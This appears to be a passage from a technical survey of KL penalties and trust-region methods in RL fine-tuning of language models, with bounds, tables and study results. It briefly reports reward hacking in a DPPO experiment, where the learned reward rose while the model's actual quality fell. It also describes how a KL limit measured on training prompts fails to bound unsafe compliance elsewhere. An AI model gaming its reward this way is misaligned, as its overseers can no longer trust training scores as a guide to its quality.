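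Better accuracy also may not require a policy far from the base model. R1-Zero's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By the two-group calculation used earlier for rare events, this requires an average divergence of at least 0.96 nats per answer. A policy could come close to this minimum by favouring correct answers that the base model already gives, unless the gains come from problems that the base model almost never solves. But an average divergence of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over a 5,000-token answer. If reasoning models end up far from their base models, much of the distance probably comes from the long, self-checking style of their answers.

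*UloRL* (2025), a method for very long answers, also removes the KL term, citing DAPO as precedent. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, includes the term in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero. But *Through the Valley* (2025), on training small models to reason, keeps the term, with a coefficient of 0.0001.

### Staying close without a penalty

A policy may stay near its starting point even if nothing in the objective requires it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, to GRPO without a KL term. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They varied the training settings across dozens of models, then tested each on the new task and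 on older skills such as general knowledge, programming and opening drawers.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task and hardly changed the older skills. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but damaged the older skills, most severely after training on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by the source of the training answers. In reinforcement learning they come from the model itself, so training mostly changes the weights of answers that the model already gives. Let P be the base model's probability of answering a prompt correctly. For any policy that is always correct,

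KL(π‖π₀) = ln(1/P) + KL(π‖π₀ given a correct answer)

The closest such policy therefore keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers. Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer half the time, correct answer B 40% of the time and correct answer C 10% of the time. The closest perfect policy gives B 80% of the time and C 20%, and is 0.69 nats from the base model. Supervised training on examples that all use C could produce an equally accurate policy, but one 2.3 nats away.

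Policy gradients provably converge to the closest perfect policy when the reward is 0 or 1, under conditions that include a convex set of possible policies, which neural networks don't generally have. In the ideal case, a KL penalty wouldn't change the proportions among correct answers either. It multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so its only effect is to leave some probability on wrong answers.

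To separate the possible causes, the researchers tried two more methods on the chemistry questions. One trained the model only on its own correct answers and behaved much like GRPO. The other trained it on both correct and wrong answers from outside sources and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own samples, not from learning from wrong answers.

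The strongest evidence comes from a small network that learned to classify clothes and to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so many different policies were equally accurate. The network was then trained further on digits alone, with either supervised training or reinforcement learning. Its loss of accuracy on clothes, plotted against KL(π₀‖π) on the digits, followed the same curve for both methods. This curve explained 96% of the variation, compared with 80% for total variation distance and 34% for the sum of absolute changes in the parameters. Supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were fully correct and as close as possible to the base model's own outputs.

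In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The theorem concerns the other direction of the divergence, KL(π‖π₀), which for the small network predicted forgetting almost as well as KL(π₀‖π) did, at 93%. In the example with answers B and C, KL(π₀‖π) is infinite for both perfect policies, because neither ever gives the wrong answer. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on the new task damages old skills, and that they did not study the largest models or online methods that learn from another policy's samples. Their tests of older skills did not cover refusals of harmful requests.

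### When an unpenalised policy collapses

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) call removing the KL penalty "often unwise". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on general requests, scored by a learned reward model, and on programming problems, scored by compiling the code and running tests. With a fixed penalty, both the divergence and the reward levelled off. Without one, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly while the divergence rose sharply.

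Unlike in overoptimisation, the training reward itself collapsed here, even on the programming task. The penalty had kept the optimisation stable, which is evidence that it does more than hedge against a bad proxy. The collapse also shows that the closeness in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments is only a tendency. The two sets of experiments used different algorithms, models and tasks, so they don't show how often such collapses occur.

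Ma and colleagues instead use the reference model as an editor. It receives the request and the trained model's answer, copies whatever is sound and corrects errors with as few changes as possible. An extra supervised term then trains the model to reproduce the edited answer. If the original needs no correction, the edited answer is identical and the term has almost no effect, however far the trained model is from the reference. Because the editor sometimes makes answers worse, training uses an edited answer only if it earns a higher reward than the original.

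With the editor, reward and divergence kept rising on both tasks. The researchers also added the editor to DAPO and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming. Its scores on four Python programming tests were on average 30.8% higher, in relative terms, than with DAPO alone. DAPO has no KL penalty, so this gain can't come from removing one. It may come from the extra supervised examples.

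The editor does not limit the distance from the reference, and its filter depends on the training reward. If a reward model overrates long answers and the editor removes padding, the shorter version gets a lower reward and training discards the correction. Such errors also make the higher reward on general requests weak evidence of better answers. A penalty that makes the reward level off is harmful if the missing reward reflects working code, but it may help if that reward comes from errors in the reward model.

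Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, agree that limits on distance can suppress useful improvement, and they train without a KL penalty even though their reward is learned. They assume that the rewards for all possible answers to a prompt could be wrong by a total of up to δ, and they minimise the largest possible regret, which is the policy's shortfall from the best policy when both are scored with the same corrected rewards. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.8 and δ is 0.5, the policy that minimises this regret gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30%. If δ is 0.2 or less, it always gives the first.

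In experiments, the method's true reward, as judged by a separate model, peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. However, a very large δ makes all possible answers equally likely, which for a language model would mean random text, whereas a very large β returns the policy to the reference. The version that adjusts δ during training also still uses KL divergence to do so.

### The prompts on which distance is measured

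Developers who track KL divergence in reasoning training usually calculate it on the training prompts, which may contain only mathematics and code. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, explain how little this guarantees about safety. If the average KL divergence over a set of prompts is κ, the rate of unsafe answers to those prompts can change by at most

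√(κ/2)

The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, but it does not extend to other prompts. A model could match its reference exactly on every mathematics problem, so that κ = 0, and still comply with every harmful request. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on a new task correlates with damage elsewhere, but this correlation does not bound the damage.

The context must also stay the same between training and testing. Latif and colleagues tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer using GRPO with β = 0.04. During training, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's request) instructed the model to refuse harmful requests. They left this prompt out of the final tests, so we can't use the κ from training to infer anything about the unsafe rate in those tests.

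The logged κ, an average per token, stayed below about 0.0019 nats. Putting this figure into the formula gives a maximum change of 3.1 percentage points, but the bound needs the divergence over a whole answer. Answers averaged about 750 to 800 tokens, so the total is about 1.4 to 1.5 nats and the bound is about 84 to 87 percentage points. This assumes that the log is accurate, but the log used the unadjusted probabilities, while the model generated its answers with settings that favour likely tokens. The unsafe rate was 15.4% before training and 15.2% in the final tests, but the low κ could not have guaranteed so small a change.

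A model's behavior can change with its context even if its parameters stay the same. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason first. When Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on in the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. The model's KL divergence from itself is zero in either mode, so a KL limit could not have detected the increase.

A KL penalty depends on the training prompts, so a parameter change that barely affects behaviour on them incurs almost no penalty, even if it alters behaviour elsewhere. A limit on the parameters themselves does not depend on any set of prompts. Latif and colleagues also trained VibeThinker-3B with evolution strategies, which test random changes to the parameters and combine them according to the resulting rewards. When each update also pulled the parameters back towards their starting values, the unsafe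 rate was 9.9%, compared with 13.8% without the pull.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the same language model provided the training rewards and judged the final answers. Latif and colleagues did not estimate how quickly the unsafe rate can change with the parameters, which would be needed to turn the pull into a bound on that rate. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with digits and clothes, parameter distance was a much worse predictor of forgetting than KL divergence.

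## 2025–2026: trust-region bounds are reworked for long generated text

When developers remove the penalty for distance from a fixed reference, the only limit left is the one around the policy that generated the latest answers. TRPO's theorem justifies that kind of limit, but it doesn't cover the usual training of language models, because its penalty is infinite without a discount and this training normally uses none. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derive bounds for answers of finite length. In these bounds, the length of the answer replaces the discount, and an answer may run to thousands of tokens.

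### Two programs, two policies

The older theorem also assumes that the learner knows exactly which policy produced its data. In language-model training, one program generates the answers and another calculates the gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two give slightly different probabilities. Li and colleagues trace the differences to three causes:

- Computers round after each addition, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results.
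- A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. When two subnetworks nearly tie for selection, a rounding error can change which one the model uses, and a token's probability can jump between 0.9 and 0.001.
- Generation and training often run at the same time, so the answers may come from parameters that are several updates old.

The rollout policy is the one that generated the answers, and the trained policy is the training program's version of it. In TRPO's proof, the two are identical before the update, so the penalty starts at zero and keeping the old policy is always a safe choice. When the generating and training programs' versions differ, the penalty is already positive before the first gradient step. A guarantee for the trained policy also doesn't carry over to the next round, because the generating program uses its own version of that policy to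 produce the next answers.

The mismatch can make PPO's corrective gradient for bad tokens that have become more likely a problem. Suppose the generating program gave such a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9. The ratio is 900, and the token gets a huge gradient because of a numerical error. (Li and colleagues' example has the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the ratio about 0.001.)

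### The classical bound for a finite answer

Suppose an answer has T tokens and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The context of a token is the prompt and the text before it. Suppose also that, in every context, the total variation distance between the rollout and trained policies is at most α, and KL(rollout‖trained) is at most δ.

Let g(c) be the expected advantage of the trained policy's next token in context c, relative to the rollout policy. No advantage is larger than 1 in absolute value, so |g(c)| is at most 2α. As in the earlier proofs, the surrogate's error comes from averaging g over the rollout policy's contexts. Each earlier token can add at most α to the distance between the two distributions of contexts, so at token t that distance is at most (t−1)α. The surrogate's error at token t is therefore at most

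2 · 2α · (t−1)α = 4(t−1)α²

Summing over the answer and applying Pinsker's inequality, α² ≤ δ/2, gives

|error| ≤ 2T(T−1)α² ≤ T(T−1)δ

With T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001, or about 1,677. The average reward can't change by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous.

### Tighter bounds

The distance between contexts, (t−1)α, is the wasteful part. By Pinsker's inequality, α can be as large as 0.0071 in the example, so the formula gives an impossible distance of 29 at the last token. Li and colleagues first cap the distance at 1. They then apply the chain rule before Pinsker's inequality. The KL divergence over the first t−1 tokens is at most (t−1)δ, so the total variation distance is at most √((t−1)δ/2), or 0.45 at the last token. As long as this stays below 1, the sum over the answer gives

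|error| ≤ (4/3)T^(3/2)δ

A third bound uses the divergence K between the two policies' distributions over whole answers:

|error| ≤ 2T√(δK)

The table shows Li and colleagues' values for T = 4,096, δ = 0.0001 and K = 0.01. The middle column uses total variation distances that are all derived from the KL figures. The last column uses smaller, assumed distances of 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole answer.

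| Bound | From KL alone | With smaller total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, with distances capped at 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Chain rule, then Pinsker | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Whole-answer distance | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as non-vacuous, but even the best values here, 8.2 and 4.1, exceed the maximum reward of 1. The last row also depends on the choice of K. With δ = 0.0001, K could be as high as 0.41 nats, and the whole-answer bound from KL alone would then be 52, worse than the 35.0 above it.

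The assumed distances give a much stronger result without the surrogate. If the distributions over whole answers differ by 0.05 in total variation, the average reward can't change by more than 0.05. The bound of 4.1 can certify an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain more than 80 times the largest possible gain.

Li and colleagues also give an adaptive bound, which replaces α with the average distance at each position, so one badly mismatched token is no longer treated as if every token were equally mismatched. They list its worst-case values, 35.0 and 24.7, but with K = 0.01 it can't exceed 5.8, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Every value in the table could also be halved, because expected rewards lie between 0 and 1 and |g(c)| is therefore at most α, not 2α. This would lower the best value to 2.0, which is still vacuous.

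At 4,096 tokens, the T^(3/2) bound falls below 1 only when δ is below about 0.000003 nats. For an answer four times as long, δ must be eight times smaller. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues limited the largest divergence to 0.05 nats, about 17,000 times the 4,096-token threshold. At δ = 0.05 nats, the bound is about 2,600.

### Discarding whole answers

Li and colleagues propose trust region masking to enforce the limit. The generating program stores its probabilities for every possible next token, and the training program uses them to calculate the exact KL divergence at each position. If the divergence at any position in an answer exceeds δ, the whole answer contributes nothing to the gradient.

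An alternative is to discard only the offending tokens. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't restore the guarantee, because the bound depends on how far apart the two policies are, and leaving terms out of the loss doesn't bring them closer. They acknowledge in a remark that the same objection applies to discarding whole answers. The mask removes answers only if the policies exceed the limit in some context, and in that case the bound no longer applies.

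Checking sampled answers can't show that the limit holds in every reachable context. If 512 independent answers all pass, as many as in one batch of Li and colleagues' experiments, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of answers would fail. But this doesn't limit the divergence in contexts that the sample missed, and nearly every text is a reachable context because a language model gives almost every text some probability. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the share of accepted answers above 70% as a check on the condition, but a single rejected answer proves that the condition is false.

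They also offer a guarantee that doesn't need the condition. Let r be the share of rejected answers, V the total variation distance between the distributions over whole answers, G the surrogate gain on accepted answers, and B a bound on the error of G. Then

J(trained) − J(rollout) ≥ G − B − r − V

This inequality is correct but can never certify an improvement. The true gain on accepted answers is at most V, and G overstates it by at most B, so G is at most V + B, which makes the right side at most −r.

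Masking can still make training more stable by removing answers with extreme ratios. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME. They used GRPO, with one program for generation and another for training. With PPO's clipping, the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew and the score fell. Masking kept the gap small and the score rising with either a limit of 0.05 nats on the largest divergence in an answer or a limit of 0.001 nats on the average. When the limits were doubled, neither worked alone, but applying both together did.

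Masking also discards long answers more often. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, 66% of answers with 4,096 tokens are kept but only 19% of those with 16,384. Li and colleagues suggest variants that average the ratio's deviation from 1 over the answer. These variants remove most of the bias against long answers but no longer check the largest divergence.

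### What a ratio misses

Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping range is poorly suited to language models because it limits relative changes in probability. Their method, divergence PPO (DPPO), instead limits an estimate of the total variation distance or the KL divergence. The simplest estimate treats the sampled token as one outcome and all other tokens as another. The estimated total variation distance is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

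They illustrate the difference with two tokens. The table applies PPO's usual range and the thresholds from their experiments to updates that move each token's probability further in the same direction.

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the rollout policy | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Probability under the trained policy | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
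| PPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | blocked | allowed |
| DPPO, total variation above 0.15 | allowed | blocked |
| DPPO, total variation above 0.2 | allowed | allowed |
| DPPO, KL above 0.05 nats | allowed | blocked |

PPO blocks the change that moves about 1% of the probability and allows the one that moves 19%. In the second context, the other tokens become 20 times as likely on average, but PPO checks their ratios only when it samples them, about once in a hundred times. DPPO blocks the second change only if its threshold is low enough. The threshold of 0.2 used in most of Qi and colleagues' large experiments still allows it.

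Like PPO, DPPO blocks an update only if it would move the sampled token's probability further from its old value, and it can't stop other tokens' gradients from changing the same probabilities. The two-outcome estimate can also be far too low. If the sampled token keeps a probability of 0.5 while another token falls from 0.4 to zero and a third gains that 0.4, the estimate is zero but the true distance is 0.4. A second version of DPPO tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately and would detect this change. Both versions give lower bounds on the true distance, but a guarantee of improvement needs an upper bound.

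### Two bounds for DPPO

Let M be the largest absolute reward, G the surrogate gain (now over all answers), and D the expected sum of the total variation distances at every token of an answer. Qi and colleagues prove that

J(trained) − J(rollout) ≥ G − 2MT(T−1)α²

J(trained) − J(rollout) ≥ G − 4MD

The first is the classical bound again. It can certify an improvement if the policies are close enough, because G can grow in proportion to α while the penalty grows with α². But G is at most 2MTα, so certifying an improvement requires α to be below 1/(T−1). Most of the large experiments allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens. At that length, α would have to be below 0.00006, about 3,000 times smaller than the threshold of 0.2.

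The second bound avoids the factor of T², and Qi and colleagues consider it better suited to long answers, but it can't certify an improvement, whatever the distance between the policies. At each token, the surrogate gain is the sum of the changes in probability, each multiplied by an expected reward between −M and M. That sum is at most 2M times the total variation distance, so G is at most 2MD over a whole answer, which is half the penalty.

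The second bound can still limit a loss, but no more tightly than a simpler argument does. The total variation distance between whole answers is at most D, so the average reward can't change by more than 2MD, whatever the surrogate predicts. The second bound allows a fall of up to 4MD if the surrogate predicts no change, and it only matches the 2MD limit at the largest possible G. With rewards of 0 or 1, the simpler limit is D, so keeping the possible loss below 0.1 over 4,096 tokens would require an average distance below 0.000024 per token.

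### DPPO in practice

Qi and colleagues first tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. They used a low-precision number format to make numerical issues easier to see.

Methods without a trust region collapsed as the mismatch between the two programs grew, even with a very low learning rate. In the earlier robot experiments, a small learning rate had often been enough to keep PPO stable without clipping. DPPO kept the mismatch small and reached nearly perfect accuracy.

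DPPO measures distance from the policy that generated the answers, as the bounds require, using that policy's stored probabilities. Many training systems instead recalculate the old policy's probabilities with the training program and measure distance from those. When Qi and colleagues changed DPPO to do the same, training collapsed. Using the stored probabilities also reduces training computation by about a quarter, because the training program doesn't have to recalculate them.

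To find what caused the collapses, they added a minimal rule to an otherwise unrestricted method. It blocked an update only if the answer was worse than average and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, which made up no more than 0.5% of the total, was enough to stabilise training. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. This supports limiting large absolute changes in probability, but a rule that allows a change of nearly 0.5 at a single token is far too loose to meet the theorem's conditions.

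In a separate experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, removing PPO's clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning much faster. The tokens clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often mark a step in the reasoning.

The large experiments used about 13,000 mathematics problems and five setups, four with versions of the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B and one with Qwen3-8B-Base. Qi and colleagues measured average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. DPPO learned faster than a version of GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit and finished with higher scores in all five setups. It also beat versions of the competing methods that reduced the mismatch by using the same subnetworks in training that were chosen during generation.

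They also tested DPPO with a learned reward. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of answers to general requests, after 150 training steps.

| | Starting model | GRPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 69.4% | 72.2% | 79.9% |
| Win rate adjusted for answer length | 59.4% | 77.1% | 80.9% |
| Learned reward at step 150 | – | 36.7 | 51.3 |
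| Learned reward at step 450 | – | 45.2 | 70.3 |

Qi and colleagues reported results from step 150 because later versions of the model scored lower on AlpacaEval even as the learned reward kept rising. They attribute this to reward hacking. DPPO's limit can't prevent reward hacking because the limit moves with the policy.

### Projecting each token's distribution

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, calculate a limit more exactly. For each token of a sampled answer, they compare the network's distribution over next tokens, p, to the old policy's distribution, p_old. If KL(p‖p_old) is above a limit, they replace p with the closest distribution that meets the limit:

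p_projected ∝ p_old^(η/(1+η)) · p^(1/(1+η))

Here η is a non-negative number that a short numerical search finds separately for each token. Suppose the probability of the common token from the earlier example falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the other tokens keep their relative proportions, and the limit is 0.05 nats. The projection sets the common token's probability to 0.945. Unlike clipping, the projection does not block the gradient.

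The exact limit applies only to the projected distribution, which training uses to calculate the loss. The network generates the next answers, and Becker and colleagues note that its output "may still deviate arbitrarily from the old policy". They therefore add a penalty that pulls the network towards the projection, which encourages it to stay within the limit but doesn't force it to. Even if the network stayed within the limit in every sampled context, its behaviour in other contexts would remain unchecked.

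A full projection would need a probability for each of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary. TROLL keeps at most 64 tokens, and 5 to 10 usually cover 99.999% of the probability. The projection's extra time and memory don't grow with the size of the network, so they matter less for larger models.

Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with clipping in several training methods. The table shows Qwen3-8B's final accuracy on held-out problems from the training collection and on other mathematics tests. Dr. GRPO corrects GRPO's bias towards long answers, and GSPO uses one ratio per answer instead of one per token.

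| | Held-out problems, clipping | Held-out problems, TROLL | Other tests, clipping | Other tests, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 58.0% |

GSPO broke down completely with clipping but not with TROLL. For GRPO and Dr. GRPO, results with TROLL and clipping differed by at most one percentage point on other tests. On programming problems, TROLL raised GRPO's success rate by 7 to 18 points, depending on the size of the Qwen3 model. TROLL changed about as many tokens as clipping did, so the gains don't come just from restricting more of them. Becker and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, where the mismatch between programs can be worst.

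### A penalty in place of a cut-off

DPPO applies a token's full gradient just inside the threshold and none just outside it, so it never pulls a token back. In June 2026, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replaced this cut-off with a smooth penalty. Their method, divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), multiplies the gradient of a token that is moving away from the rollout policy by

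1 − |change in probability|/δ

where δ is now a limit on the change in probability. With δ = 0.2, the common token that fell by 0.19 keeps 5% of its gradient. If it had fallen by 0.3, the factor would be −0.5 and training would push it back. For a token that is already moving back, the minus sign becomes a plus, which speeds up its return.

An earlier method, simple policy optimization, computes the same kind of factor from the ratio's distance from 1. With a ratio limit of 0.2, its factor for the rare token whose ratio was 100 is −494, while DRPO's is 0.95. Yao and colleagues also report that ordinary KL and total variation penalties can do worse than DRPO because the gradients of these penalties also depend on the ratio. They found DRPO more stable and efficient across several model sizes, architectures and numerical precisions.

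None of these methods enforces the conditions of an improvement theorem.

| Method | What it limits | Main cost | Why the guarantee fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region masking | Largest KL at any token of an accepted answer | Stored probabilities for the full vocabulary, and discarded answers | Rejecting an answer does not bring the policies closer |
| DPPO | Estimated distance at each sampled token | Very little with the two-outcome estimate | The estimate can be too low, and blocked tokens can still move |
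| TROLL | KL of the projected distribution | A projection using up to 64 probabilities per token | The network can move beyond its projection |
| DRPO | Change in the sampled token's probability, through a penalty | Only the sampled token's two probabilities | A penalty sets no maximum |

Limits on absolute changes in probability also protect uncommon tokens only weakly. With a threshold of 0.2, neither DPPO's total variation version nor DRPO's penalty stops a token with a probability of 0.15 from falling to zero. If the probability reached zero, KL(rollout‖trained) would be infinite and the model would never sample that token again in that context. PPO would stop applying that token's own gradient once its probability fell below 0.12.
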